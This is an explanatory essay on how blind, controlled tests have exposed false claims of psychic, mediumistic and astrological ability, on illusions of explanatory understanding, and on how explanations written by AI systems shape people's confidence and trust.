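A false explanation can also change what people report about their own minds. In *Simulated thought insertion*, Jay Olson and colleagues (2016) used a sham brain scanner and told 60 participants that it could read and influence thoughts. Participants lay inside it and chose arbitrary numbers, while the experimenters used magic tricks to make the machine seem to guess the numbers in one task and plant them in another. Participants felt less in control and took longer to choose when they thought the machine was influencing them. Some described an unknown source pushing them towards particular numbers.

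Someone who doubts a performer's explanation might check it against their own experience and find it confirmed, because the explanation has shaped that experience. In *Emulating future neurotechnology using magic* (2023), Olson and colleagues used a sham machine to give 59 people random feedback on what their brains supposedly revealed about their attitudes to charity. About 80 percent of participants came up with reasons why the feedback might be right, an example of the personal validation also seen in astrology. Their stated attitudes shifted towards the feedback, but their donations did not.

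Telling people that a machine is fake may not protect them for long. Lesaffre and colleagues mention studies in which researchers told participants that a mock scanner was not real. A week later, many participants seemed to have forgotten.

### Project Alpha

Scientists are used to studying things that don't try to fool them. In 1979 Washington University in St. Louis set up a laboratory for psychical research with a $500,000 grant from James McDonnell, the chairman of an aircraft company. Its director, the physicist Peter Phillips, was interested in psychokinesis, the supposed ability to move or bend objects by thought. The magician James Randi sent him two conjurors, Steve Shaw and Michael Edwards, who posed as psychics. According to The Skeptic's Dictionary's *Project Alpha*, they were 18 and 17 when the project began. They bent metal by trickery, often using only simple misdirection.

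Before testing began, according to Wikipedia's *Project Alpha*, Randi sent the laboratory a letter listing eleven things to beware of and suggesting ways to avoid them, including sticking rigidly to the test protocol. If the protocol is flexible, a trickster can drop a task that is going badly and propose one for which he has a method. Phillips preferred to start by letting the two young men show what they could do, and in August 1981 the laboratory told a convention of parapsychologists that it had observed apparent psychokinesis.

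By then the staff had shown Randi their results, heard a rumour that their subjects were tricksters, and begun to take his advice. The two subjects had impressed the laboratory when they had a free hand, but the staff saw no psychic effects in new experiments under strict controls, and stopped working with the pair in 1982. Randi revealed the hoax at a press conference in January 1983. The change in conditions, which a conjuror had prompted, protected the researchers.

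People still disagree about how badly the laboratory failed. The Skeptic's Dictionary says the conjurors fooled scientists for four years, over more than 160 hours of experiments. Phillips, in *The Project Alpha Papers* (2015), says the deception worked only at the beginning and complains that sceptics leave out the controlled experiments. He also points out that his 1981 film opened with a statement that it was not proof of psychokinesis. The Psi Encyclopedia article *James Randi* also calls accounts of Randi's hoaxes exaggerated. Phillips has a reputation to defend, but the published reports of the controlled experiments support him on the dates. The four-year figure roughly covers the whole project, including the months after testing had stopped.

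Randi called the hoax a scientific experiment to test whether the laboratory could cope with magicians. It was weak as an experiment because a few chosen targets cannot show how often scientists fall for tricks, but it does show that they can. A 1983 US government memo released by the CIA was hostile to Randi's project, but its author was also defending a secret programme of psychic research. Phillips objected that it was unethical to lie to honest people and expose them to ridicule.

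The critics also disagreed about precautions. The writer Martin Gardner thought experimenters should suspect deception from the start and use hidden cameras, but Phillips believed hidden cameras would have got him into trouble with the university's ethics committee. Harry Collins, writing in *New Scientist*, saw no need for a magician to attend every experiment. He suggested that researchers publish a strict protocol and challenge magicians to produce the same effects under it. This is an easy way to find weaknesses, although a better magician may later find a way around a protocol that today's magicians could not.

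Another commentator, L. Lasagna, defended the laboratory's openness: "I'd rather err occasionally than miss a real live miracle." Lasagna preferred false acceptance to false rejection, which is reasonable when a discovery would be valuable and mistakes do little harm. But strict controls cause a false rejection only if a real ability would fail under them.

### How much does a success prove?

Suppose, for illustration, that a genuine mind reader would name at least four of the five colours nine times out of ten. Luck would produce that result about once in 300 attempts, so a success multiplies the odds of mind reading over luck by about 270. But a performer with a trick die can name four colours whenever he likes. The success is slightly more likely if he is cheating than if he can read minds, so it gives the audience no reason to favour mind reading over trickery.

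Trickery would be harder if the researchers supplied the dice, chose the volunteers and kept the performer in another room. If it then succeeded only once in 100 attempts, the same four colours would raise the odds of mind reading relative to trickery 90-fold. Someone who had thought trickery a thousand times more likely than mind reading would still favour trickery, by about 11 to 1, but would have good reason to run the test again.

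An impressive success is weak evidence of a claimed ability when the claimant chose the task and the conditions. It isn't evidence against the ability, because a person who has it may also prefer to demonstrate it in familiar surroundings. Anthropic's attack on HAWK is better evidence than a stage performance because outsiders can test it. A successful test shows that the attack works, but not how much of it the AI model found by itself.

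## What kinds of test have exposed false claims of psychic knowledge?

Ray Hyman lost his faith in palmistry after a professional mentalist he respected suggested that, as an experiment, Hyman tell people the opposite of what he saw in their palms. Hyman tried this on a few clients and found, to his "surprise and horror", that the readings were as successful as ever.

If the lines on a palm reveal character, and clients can recognise a true description of themselves, Hyman's reversed readings should have pleased them less. He changed nothing else. He still held the client's hand, spoke with confidence and watched for reactions, so these things probably satisfied people, rather than the lines. Asking another hundred clients whether they liked an ordinary reading would not have shown him this, because they would have liked it whether or not palmistry worked.

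The experiment was informal, and Hyman knew which readings he had reversed, so he may have worked harder on them. Many statements about character also fit a person as well as their opposites do. The result is therefore only weak evidence that palms reveal nothing, but good evidence that clients' satisfaction doesn't show that palm reading works.

Hyman removed the supposed source of knowledge and kept everything else. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst instead removed other ways of getting the answer when he tested Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out answers with a hoof, even for strangers when his owner was away, and a commission found no trickery in 1904. Pfungst used questioners who did not know the answer, for example because they held up a number card without looking at it. A horse that could calculate would have done just as well,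 but Hans nearly always failed. He also failed when he could not see the questioner. Pfungst worked out that people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and straightened up when the taps reached the right number, which was when Hans stopped. They did not know they were doing this, so there was no fraud for the commission to find.

People can also supply answers for other people without knowing it. In facilitated communication, a helper supports the hand or arm of someone who cannot speak while that person types. According to ABAI, an association of behaviour analysts, staff at O.D. Heck, an American institution, could not imagine that they were making the mistakes researchers had found elsewhere. They designed their own double-blind test, with advice from the helpers, and found no evidence that their clients were typing anything meaningful, because the helpers had been producing the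 words themselves.

### The parts of a sound test

In one of the psychologist Gary Schwartz's experiments with mediums, a sitter (the person for whom a medium gives a reading) answered yes or no to the mediums' questions and later rated 82 percent of their statements as definitely correct. Wiseman and O'Keeffe (2001) objected that Schwartz's studies allowed bias in the ratings and used an unsuitable control group. The sitter knew the readings were for her, and nobody could tell how many statements she would have accepted from a reading meant for someone else.

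A sound test needs at least five precautions.

| Precaution | The error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Researchers define success beforehand. | People stretch a vague answer to fit the facts. If a psychic says that a weapon is near "a large body of water", a stream, a lake or the sea may count as a success. |
| The claimant gets no feedback. | The claimant picks up the answer from someone who knows it, as Clever Hans did. |
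| Raters don't know which reading is theirs. | Someone who hopes to hear from a dead relative marks their own reading generously. |
| Raters also judge decoys, which are readings meant for other people. | Statements that fit almost everyone pass for knowledge of one person. |
| Researchers count every trial. | Lucky successes become famous and the failures disappear. |

Suppose five sitters each see the same five anonymous readings and try to pick the one meant for them, without consulting each other. All five might pick the same flattering, general reading, but it was meant for only one of them, so only one would be right. Random guessing would also produce one correct choice on average.

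A medium with no ability will sometimes do better by luck. The chance that exactly four sitters choose correctly is 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8, or 0.64 percent, and the chance that all five do is 0.2⁵, or 0.03 percent, so four or more successes occur by luck in about 0.7 percent of tests. Four is therefore a reasonable pass mark for one medium, but if 100 mediums without any ability took the test, the chance that at least one would pass is about 49 percent. A newspaper that reported only the pass would make it seem far more impressive than it was.

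A medium who does know something can also fail a test this small. If each sitter had a 60 percent chance of recognising the right reading, three times the rate expected by chance, the medium would reach four successes only about a third of the time. With 20 sitters and a pass mark of nine, the same medium would pass about 94 percent of the time, and a medium with no ability would pass about 1 percent of the time.

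### Mediums in separate rooms

Ciarán O'Keeffe and Richard Wiseman designed a test to meet the objections to earlier research. *Testing mediums* (Jarrett, 2005) describes how five professional mediums each gave an hour-long reading for each of five sitters. The mediums never met the sitters, who sat in a different room and did not hear the readings. The sitters later rated how well every statement from all 25 transcripts applied to them, without knowing which readings were theirs. Each sitter had one reading a day for five days, so a remark about the day of the week could not help them identify their own readings.

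In *Testing alleged mediumship* (O'Keeffe and Wiseman, 2005), sitters rated statements from readings intended for them and for other sitters. With one exception, the intended sitters tended to rate the statements in a reading as less appropriate to them than the other sitters did. Some statements, such as "Yes, a relative. Is it a man?", scored well with everyone. O'Keeffe and Wiseman concluded that the results did not support the existence of genuine mediumistic ability.

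Julie Beischel, who studies mediums at the Windbridge Institute in the United States, sets out objections to this test in Psi Encyclopedia's *Modern Mental Mediumship Research (Overview)*. The researchers recruited from a list of certified mediums without first testing who could work under laboratory conditions. Each medium sat alone in front of a camera and gave five readings in five and a half hours. Some of the items sitters rated contained several statements. Tiredness and clumsy items could hide a weak ability. But these mediums were professionals certified by a Spiritualist organisation, and their clients have no better way of choosing one than such a certificate.

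### Astrologers and personality profiles

The best-known test of astrology is by the physicist Shawn Carlson, who published it in *Nature* in 1985. According to an earlier version, *Double-Blind Test of Astrology* (Carlson, 1983), astrologers advised on the design. Each participating astrologer received people's natal charts, which show the positions of the planets at birth. Each chart came with three profiles from a standard personality questionnaire, one of which belonged to the chart's owner. Guessing would pick out the right profile a third of the time, and the advisers predicted that astrologers would do so at least half the time.

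Carlson replaced names with random code numbers and left the key with a colleague. He decided beforehand that a result would have to differ from a prediction by at least 2.5 standard deviations to count against it. The astrologers chose correctly for 40 of 116 charts, or 34 percent, which was 3.3 standard deviations below their advisers' prediction.

In another part of the experiment, 83 volunteers each read three descriptions and tried to pick the one an astrologer had written from their own chart. They also succeeded 34 percent of the time. Carlson drew no conclusion from this, because the volunteers did not reliably recognise their own questionnaire profiles either. If people cannot recognise an accurate description of themselves, astrologers could be right every time and still fail the test. Carlson estimated that about 30 percent of the experiments claiming to support astrology had this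 problem. Researchers can guard against it by including some answers they know to be right and checking whether participants can pick them out.

The psychologist Suitbert Ertel challenged Carlson's analysis in *Appraisal of Shawn Carlson's Renowned Astrology Tests* (2009). He pointed out that Carlson had planned to count how often the right profile came first or second. It did so 86 times, compared with 77.3 expected by chance, and a result at least that high would occur by chance about 5 percent of the time. The astrologers' ratings of how well each profile fitted also slightly favoured the right ones (p = .037). Ertel also complained that randomly chosen profiles were sometimes too similar to tell apart, and that one astrologer whom Carlson thanked for valuable suggestions said Carlson had followed none of them.

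Neither of Ertel's results reaches the threshold Carlson had set, and the two are not independent, because the same astrologers judged the same charts. *U-turn in Carlson's Astrology Test?* (Currey, 2011) presented the reanalyses as new scientific support for astrology, but Ertel thought the evidence was not enough to verify it. Ertel was right that Carlson claimed too much. With 116 charts, a success rate of 34 percent is compatible with a true rate from about 26 to 43 percent. The experiment contradicts the prediction of 50 percent but cannot rule out a small effect.

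In *Can astrologers truly gain insights about people from entire astrological charts?*, Greenberg and Ferretti (2024) tested 152 people who had experience with astrology and expected to beat chance. Six astrologers helped design the test. For each of 12 strangers, participants read 50 pieces of information, including a brief life story, and tried to pick the person's real chart out of five. They averaged 2.49 correct answers, compared with the 2.4 expected from guessing. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 2.29 to 2.70, so an average advantage of more than about 0.3 of an answer is unlikely.

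Nobody got more than five right. The five participants who called themselves world-class experts thought afterwards that they had got an average of 10.2 right, but their actual average was 2.2. The astrologers did not agree with each other much either. Two members of the most expert group chose the same chart 28 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected by chance.

The 29 participants with experience of Hellenistic astrology did better, averaging 2.9 correct answers, which on its own would be statistically significant (p = .036). But Greenberg and Ferretti had looked at 20 kinds of astrology, and one in 20 tests will reach significance by luck. The difference was no longer significant after they corrected for this. Their overall result agrees with a meta-analysis of more than forty controlled studies, published on the website Astrology and Science, which found that astrologers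 did not perform significantly better than chance.

### Psychic detectives

Unlike mediums in front of an audience, psychics who say they help the police can make many predictions about a crime and wait for the police to solve it. People then remember the predictions that came true. For a television series, Wiseman, West and Stemman (1996), in *An Experimental Test of Psychic Detection*, therefore tested three psychics on crimes that the police had already solved. Police in Hertfordshire said they took one of the psychics' dreams seriously and acted on them.

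The psychics and three psychology students handled an object from each of three crimes. They then received 18 statements, six true of each crime, and tried to match each statement to the right object. Guessing would get an average of two of the six right for each crime. The psychics averaged 2.1 and the students 2.3, and no individual did significantly better than chance.

A list of statements might leave out something a psychic really knew, so the researchers also had two judges rate the accuracy of everything the participants had said while holding the objects. The psychics made 39 statements and the students made 20. On a seven-point scale, the psychics' statements averaged 3.8 and the students' averaged 5.6, but the difference was not statistically significant. Many of the correct statements were obvious, such as that a scarf had been used in a strangling. The study found no sign of psychic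 ability, though with only three people in each group, it could have missed a modest one.

The students thought they had done badly, but all three psychics thought they had done well, even after hearing what the crimes were. The psychic the police had endorsed recalled saying, correctly, that a woman had been raped and murdered, but forgot that he had also given the wrong place and a wrong description of the killer. He later told a national television audience that he had proved his abilities in the laboratory, and anyone who heard only the broadcast would have wrongly thought he had passed the test.

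### Mediums who passed

Some blind tests have favoured mediums. The Bial Foundation's *Investigation of Mediums Who Claim to Give Information about Deceased Persons* summarises work that Emily Kelly and Dianne Arcangel published in 2011. A stand-in who knew little or nothing about the dead person took the sitter's place, so the medium could not pick up useful cues. The first stage, with four mediums and 12 sitters, produced no significant results. For the second, the researchers sent the mediums photographs of the dead and asked sitters to rank whole transcripts instead of scoring each item.

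Each sitter in the second stage ranked six transcripts, one of which was their own. Of the 37 who returned their rankings, 14 ranked their own first, while about six would be expected to do so by chance. Chance alone would produce 14 or more in about one study in 600. Personal validation cannot explain this result, because the sitters did not know which transcript was theirs.

The photographs might explain it. A photograph shows a person's sex and approximate age, and often something about their health and when they lived. A medium who described only what the photograph suggested would beat chance unless the decoys were for people who looked similar. Beischel, who thinks some mediums do have unexplained knowledge, also counts the photographs as a failure of blinding. IFLScience's *Psychic mediums performed worse than controls when trying to contact the dead* describes a later study in which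 12 mediums did worse than 12 other people at judging from 180 photographs how someone had died.

Beischel's own group used telephone readings instead of photographs. As Beischel describes the experiments, mediums give readings to an experimenter who stands in for the sitter and knows nothing about the person who has died. In *Anomalous information reception by research mediums under blinded conditions II* (2015), Beischel, Boccuzzi and colleagues tested 20 mediums whom the institute had screened and certified. Sitters scored the reading meant for them and a decoy without knowing which was which. In 58 comparisons they chose the right reading more often than chance would predict (p = .01), or roughly two times in three. They also gave the right readings higher scores for accuracy. The researchers concluded that the most likely explanation was a "non-local source", meaning one beyond the ordinary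 senses.

Battista, Gauvrit and LeBel (2015), in *Madness in the Method*, called an earlier study by Beischel and Schwartz one of the most rigorous studies of mediums so far, but argued that it misapplied its statistical tests. They also thought it left researchers too much freedom to choose how to analyse the data after seeing them. The 2015 experiment partly answers these criticisms by repeating the finding with more readings. But a repeated study can make the same error if researchers are still free to choose their analysis.

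Other groups have had less success. *Forced-choice experiment on Anomalous Information Reception* (2022) found insufficient evidence of the ability, although its mediums scored higher than its nonbelievers. *Controlled Experiments involving Anomalous Information Reception with Mediums* (Silva and Moreira-Almeida, 2023) compared seven of the better-controlled studies and found conflicting results. Positive results seemed more likely when researchers chose mediums who had done well before, recruited motivated sitters and gave the medium some information about the dead person. Choosing previously successful mediums is a fair way to look for a rare ability. Results are harder to interpret when mediums are given information, because it would help an ordinary guesser as well as a real medium trying to find the right person.

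These findings justify further tests, but not yet belief in mediums. A small flaw in the blinding or analysis could raise the share of correct choices from one in two to two in three. Such flaws are common, whereas knowledge from the dead would overturn much established science. Even at face value, the results fall well short of what psychics usually promise. French (2013), in *Searching for superhuman*, notes that they typically claim at least 90 percent accuracy.

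Two sceptics and an agnostic have agreed on a test that would be more convincing (LeBel, Augustine and Rock, 2022, in *Beyond the BICS Essay Contest*). The agnostic, Adam Rock, also co-authored the 2015 study. The three propose recruiting ten people in hospices, each of whom would agree to try to contact some of ten mediums after death. The mediums would not know who these people were. To succeed, a medium would have to report the right names within 30 days of the deaths, in more than half of the cases. The researchers would publish their methods of analysis in advance, and nobody would have to judge whether a vague description fitted.

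### The need for a known answer

A fair test can also confirm a claim that sounds absurd. Arthur Lintgen, an American doctor, said he could identify orchestral music by looking at the grooves of a vinyl record. James Randi, the magician behind Project Alpha, tested him and found that he could. French points out that Lintgen had no paranormal explanation. He knew the repertoire from Beethoven onwards extremely well and could see from the grooves how long and how loud each passage was.

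Randi could check the answers because the recordings were known. The other tests also relied on facts that someone could look up or recognise, such as the details of a sitter's life or a solved crime. O'Keeffe and Wiseman suggest using their method to test ordinary claims of expertise in clinical, occupational and forensic work, where such facts are often available. Researchers can also test an AI system on problems whose solutions they have kept from it. Success on these problems is evidence about its other answers only if the ability carries over to problems that nobody has solved.

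The first Los Angeles police study of psychics, in 1979, shows how hard it can be to check their claims. Twelve psychics described four crimes from physical evidence, and Wiseman, West and Stemman report that they identified an average of only 4 of the 21 key facts about the first crime. The scoring was open to dispute because it counted a psychic's silence about a key fact as an error and ignored statements about anything else. Two of the four crimes were unsolved, so the researchers could not have known whether a psychic had described the killer correctly in those cases.

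## Why do people feel they understand what they cannot assess?

People who can't check a claim against a known answer can still ask whether it makes sense to them. But people are poor judges of their own understanding. They overestimate how well they understand everyday objects, and may feel they understand something better just because they could look up the explanation online. A title or technical language can also make an empty explanation more satisfying.

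### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, people's belief that they understand how things work in more detail than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. Next they wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of the items. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower than at the start.

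The illusion is stronger for some kinds of knowledge than for others, so it is not just general overconfidence. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, note that it was much weaker for facts and stories, and absent for procedures such as cooking. People who don't know the capital of Mongolia usually notice at once that they can't name it. With a machine, people can more easily mistake one kind of knowledge for another. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that they confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how short-range radio works.

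Rozenblit and Keil's first study had only 16 participants, all graduate students at Yale, but later researchers found the illusion in children and in novice and expert adults. It is less clear why the ratings fall. The usual explanation is that people discover gaps in their knowledge when they try to explain something. If so, someone who struggles to explain a zip should become less confident about zips but not about snow.

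*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) tested this in three experiments. Participants rated how well they understood six items, explained one of them, and then rated all six again. In the second and third experiments, a comparison group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. The first two experiments used only mechanical devices, and the third added natural phenomena and economic questions. The table gives the average fall in ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7.

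| Experiment | The item people explained | The items they did not explain | All items, for people who explained nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.54 | (no comparison group) |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

People also became less confident about things they had not tried to explain, so trying to explain something seems to make them more modest in general. Part of the fall in confidence came simply from rating the same items twice. In the third experiment, people who explained an item lowered their rating of it by only 0.06 points more than the comparison group did. Meyers and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies with comparison groups had usually found no fall without an explanation. More people may also have dropped out of the groups that had to explain something. Still, the changes were small, and the average first ratings were only about 3.5 to 4.1,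 so participants had not claimed a thorough understanding to begin with.

People may not change their beliefs when they realise they understand less than they thought. In 2013 Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that people took less extreme political positions after trying to explain how policies worked. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two later failed attempts to repeat this result. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) found that people said they understood the policies less after explaining them, but their positions were no more moderate. Walker and colleagues (2023) found more extreme positions among people who had set out their understanding of a policy, according to FORRT's *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*. A user who tries and fails to explain an AI's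 answer may therefore still believe it, even after realising that they don't understand it.

### Borrowing other people's knowledge

People can also mistake knowledge they have access to for their own knowledge. Matthew Fisher describes nine experiments that he, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil published in 2015. Half of the participants looked up answers online to questions such as why the moon has phases, while the other half were given the same answers. All then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics without outside help. Those who had searched rated themselves higher, even when their searches had found nothing useful.

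Attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) found the effect again in four experiments. In the last, participants who did not search but saw a list of search results with previews before reading the explanations were as confident as those who had searched. A brief preview may make an explanation feel familiar, and people may mistake that familiarity for knowledge. But *Online Search Begets Online Search, but Not Always Inflated Metacognitive Judgments* (Bittner and Storm, 2021) found no conclusive evidence that searching changes how people judge their own knowledge.

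Comparing people's confidence with what they learned is more informative than looking at confidence ratings alone, because people who have searched might really know more. Fisher, Smiley and Grillo (2021) found in *Information without knowledge* that people who searched online for information learned less than people who received it directly, but were at least as confident.

People may even feel they understand something just because they hear that somebody else does. For *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (2016), Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb invented natural phenomena and told some participants that scientists understood them, and others that scientists did not yet. The phenomena included a glowing rock and a weather system with helium rain, according to Brown University (2016). Nobody received an explanation, yet participants rated their own understanding higher when told that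 scientists understood. The effect was small, and most ratings were low. Fullerton, Sloman and Chan also found the effect in China, in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*.

The effect disappeared when the scientists supposedly kept their explanation secret, which suggests that people respond to knowledge they could get. This is partly sensible, because someone who can look up how something works is closer to understanding it than someone who can't, and for many purposes that is enough. But being able to get an explanation doesn't help someone judge whether it is right. If the finding extends to AI, the December cryptography announcement should have given the public little sense of understanding, because the companies withheld their methods. A chatbot that will explain anything on request could have a much stronger effect.

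### Neuroscience, nonsense and Dr Fox

For *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Skolnick Weisberg and colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with either a good explanation or a bad one that mostly restated the finding. Some explanations mentioned brain scans or brain regions, which added nothing to the logic. Laypeople and students on a neuroscience course found explanations more satisfying with the irrelevant neuroscience, especially the bad ones. Experts did not, and they found good explanations less satisfying when the neuroscience was added.

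Later work supports the effect of neuroscience language but not of brain images. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) found that irrelevant neuroscience again made explanations more appealing, and that adding brain images made no further difference. In ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people, Michael and colleagues (2013) found that a brain image had little or no effect on how persuasive an article was. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) found a similar preference in other sciences. People preferred explanations that referred to a more fundamental science, such as chemistry in an explanation of something biological, even if the reference was irrelevant. So the effect may not be specific to neuroscience, and people seem to like any explanation that appears to go one level deeper. The illusion of explanatory depth would make them least able to notice at that level that the explanation is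 empty.

Writers often cite the "Dr Fox" lecture as proof that an audience will accept anything from a lively speaker. In 1973, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly reported hiring an actor to lecture as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematical game theory to the education of physicians. They coached him to be warm and funny while contradicting himself, inventing words and drawing conclusions that didn't follow. One group of educators and mental health professionals heard him live, and two other groups watched a recording. Most of the 55 people gave favourable answers on a questionnaire, and one claimed to have read Fox's publications.

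But the researchers had no genuine lecture to compare it with, and they did not ask whether listeners thought they had learned any game theory. They asked, for example, whether the speaker seemed interested in his subject and whether he stimulated the audience's thinking. A listener could truthfully say yes to both and still suspect that the lecture was empty. When Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad showed the original recording to new audiences in 2014, people still enjoyed it but generally did not believe they had learned from it.

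Lively delivery distorts ratings. In a 1982 review of experiments inspired by Dr Fox, Abrami, Leventhal and Perry concluded that a lecturer's expressiveness had a large effect on students' ratings and a small one on how much they learned, while the amount of content had a small effect on ratings and a large one on learning. RLHF could therefore reward lively answers from a model even when the liveliness doesn't mislead people about how much they have learned.

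Obscurity can also impress people if they already trust the speaker. In *The Guru Effect* (2010), the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber explains that people normally assume a speaker has something relevant to say, and that they try harder to interpret someone they consider an authority. If they still cannot find a clear meaning, they can conclude either that the statement is empty or that it is too deep for them. Trust in the speaker makes the second conclusion more likely, and the apparent depth then seems to justify the trust. Followers who discuss the guru's words strengthen the effect, because each sees that the others are impressed.

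Sperber offers an argument rather than an experiment, and the reasoning he describes is sometimes sound. Most people who accept quantum mechanics are right to do so, even though they cannot follow it. They can rely on physicists' predictions, which anyone with the equipment can test, whereas a guru's followers have only the obscure statements and one another to rely on.

In a study published in 2022, Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues showed 10,195 people in 24 countries meaningless statements attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual guru. People in every country found the statements more credible when they were attributed to the scientist. About 76 percent rated the scientist's statement at or above the midpoint of the credibility scale, compared with 55 percent for the guru's. The preference for the scientist was smaller among more religious people.

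It is reasonable to trust an unfamiliar statement more when it comes from a scientist, since scientists are more often right about the things they study. The participants' mistake was failing to notice that the statement was meaningless, and a credible source made that mistake more likely. The figures for ratings "at or above the midpoint" also include people who had no opinion either way.

### Explanations from AI systems

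A chatbot can supply plausible mechanisms, technical terms and a fluent style in every answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Mark Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) measured how well people judge such answers. Participants read language models' answers to multiple-choice and short factual questions, along with the models' explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

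Participants overestimated how often the models were right. This was a gap in calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often answers are actually right. There was also a gap in discrimination, because the models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones considerably better than the participants did. The models therefore contained useful information about their own reliability that their explanations did not convey.

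Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers changed the wording to express the model's uncertainty. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are now well out of date. A more accurate model could close the first gap without helping people identify its wrong answers.

AI explanations can also make people overestimate how well they understand the AI. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites work by Michael Chromik and colleagues on explainable AI, meaning methods that try to show why a system made a decision. After seeing the explanations, users felt they understood the system but did badly at predicting what it would decide in new cases. Prediction is a better test of understanding than users' own ratings because predictions can be checked against the system's actual decisions.

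Language models can now write such explanations. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (November 2026) compared charts of an AI's decision-making with and without text written by a language model. The text raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and their trust in the AI by 0.26. The increase in perceived understanding appeared to account for part of the increase in trust. If the text helped people understand the system better, they had good reason to change how much they trusted it. But the ratings alone cannot show whether people understood more or had the false confidence that Chromik and colleagues found.

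In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (May 2026), participants judged whether AI answers to problems were correct and said how familiar they were with each problem. Those who knew the answer could check the AI without any explanation. Those who thought they might solve the problem with more time were most likely to accept a wrong answer when they saw a short explanation of where it came from. They judged answers best when they saw points for and against them.

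People who had no idea how to solve the problem did better with any type of explanation than with the answer alone. The points for and against helped them most, along with the model's reasoning, in full or in summary. This is hard to reconcile with the view that explanations only create an illusion of understanding. Even a novice may notice that an argument contradicts itself or doesn't support its conclusion. The content of an explanation seems to matter as much as having one, and a list of weaknesses also gives people reasons to reject an answer.

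### Illusions of understanding in science

Most scientists are novices outside their own specialities, and AI makes it easier for them to work there. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warn that science may come to "produce more but understand less". They describe three illusions. Scientists may overestimate how deeply they understand a phenomenon because an AI model predicts it well. They may think they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test. They may also believe that an AI tool has no standpoint, when it reflects its training data and the people who built it.

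Messeri and Crockett worry most about many scientists relying on the same tools. A laboratory that works differently may notice when another misunderstands a result, but laboratories with the same tools and habits may all miss the same error. Earlier research in psychology and the social study of science supports this warning well, but they did not measure how often scientists deceive themselves. Scientists can also gain real understanding from AI, for instance by asking it to explain an unfamiliar method and then working through an example.

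Later writers disagree about how much of this is an illusion. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that such illusions will increase as search engines and AI make answers easier to get, especially if people mistake a shallow explanation from a trusted source for a deep one. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, points out that every scientific explanation is incomplete because the world is too complicated to describe fully. Incompleteness alone does not mean that a scientist who treats an explanation as provisional has an illusion of understanding.

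Heck recommends formal models and preregistration, which means publishing a study's plan before running the study. Both force scientists to state exactly what they expect, much as Rozenblit and Keil made people write out each step. These methods work less well if an AI writes the model or the plan, because a scientist can then submit a precise statement without understanding it.

### A conference that makes authors explain their work

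The organisers of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, are now dealing with this problem. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee for the 2027 conference says that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone cares about them. The committee worries about poor papers, speakers who cannot answer basic questions, and the number of submissions. The two previous conferences each received about 800 submissions, and STOC's public list for 2027 contains 1,665.

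The committee allows both authors and reviewers to use AI, but each author may appear on at most five papers. The papers are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains it. Huiberts (2026) notes in *The STOC Video* that the conference has asked for videos since 2020, originally because of the pandemic. Reviewers may now use them as evidence that the authors understand their own work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, each video should last 20 to 30 minutes and cover the main ideas of the proofs and the difficulties the authors overcame. The presenter must be a listed author who is visible on screen. AI may help with the slides but not give the talk.

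Research on explanation partly supports the committee. Authors who have to explain each step may find gaps they hadn't noticed, and the viewers are experts, who are harder to impress than Dr Fox's audience or Weisberg's laypeople. But an author can rehearse a script that an AI helped to write, and reviewers can't ask a recording the basic questions the committee is worried about.

The video tests the author's understanding, not the proof's correctness. STOC keeps the two partly separate by requiring every claim and proof to appear in the paper, but it also lets reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. That rule makes sense for choosing speakers. Using it to judge results would lead to false rejections, because an AI can find a correct proof that the paper's human author cannot explain.

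Reviewers do not have to watch the videos, and watching them all would also take a long time. If all 1,665 papers came with a video of the recommended length, the videos would total 555 to 833 hours, or about six to eight hours for each of the 99 committee members if only one person watched each video.

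## Do AI systems convince people in the way that psychics do?

In July 2023 the web developer and writer Baldur Bjarnason published an essay called "The LLMentalist Effect". It argues that chatbots convince people of their intelligence the same way psychics convince clients of their powers. The title combines "mentalist" with LLM, short for large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the comparison "both damning and correct" in *LLMs aren't very bright. Why are so many people fooled?*

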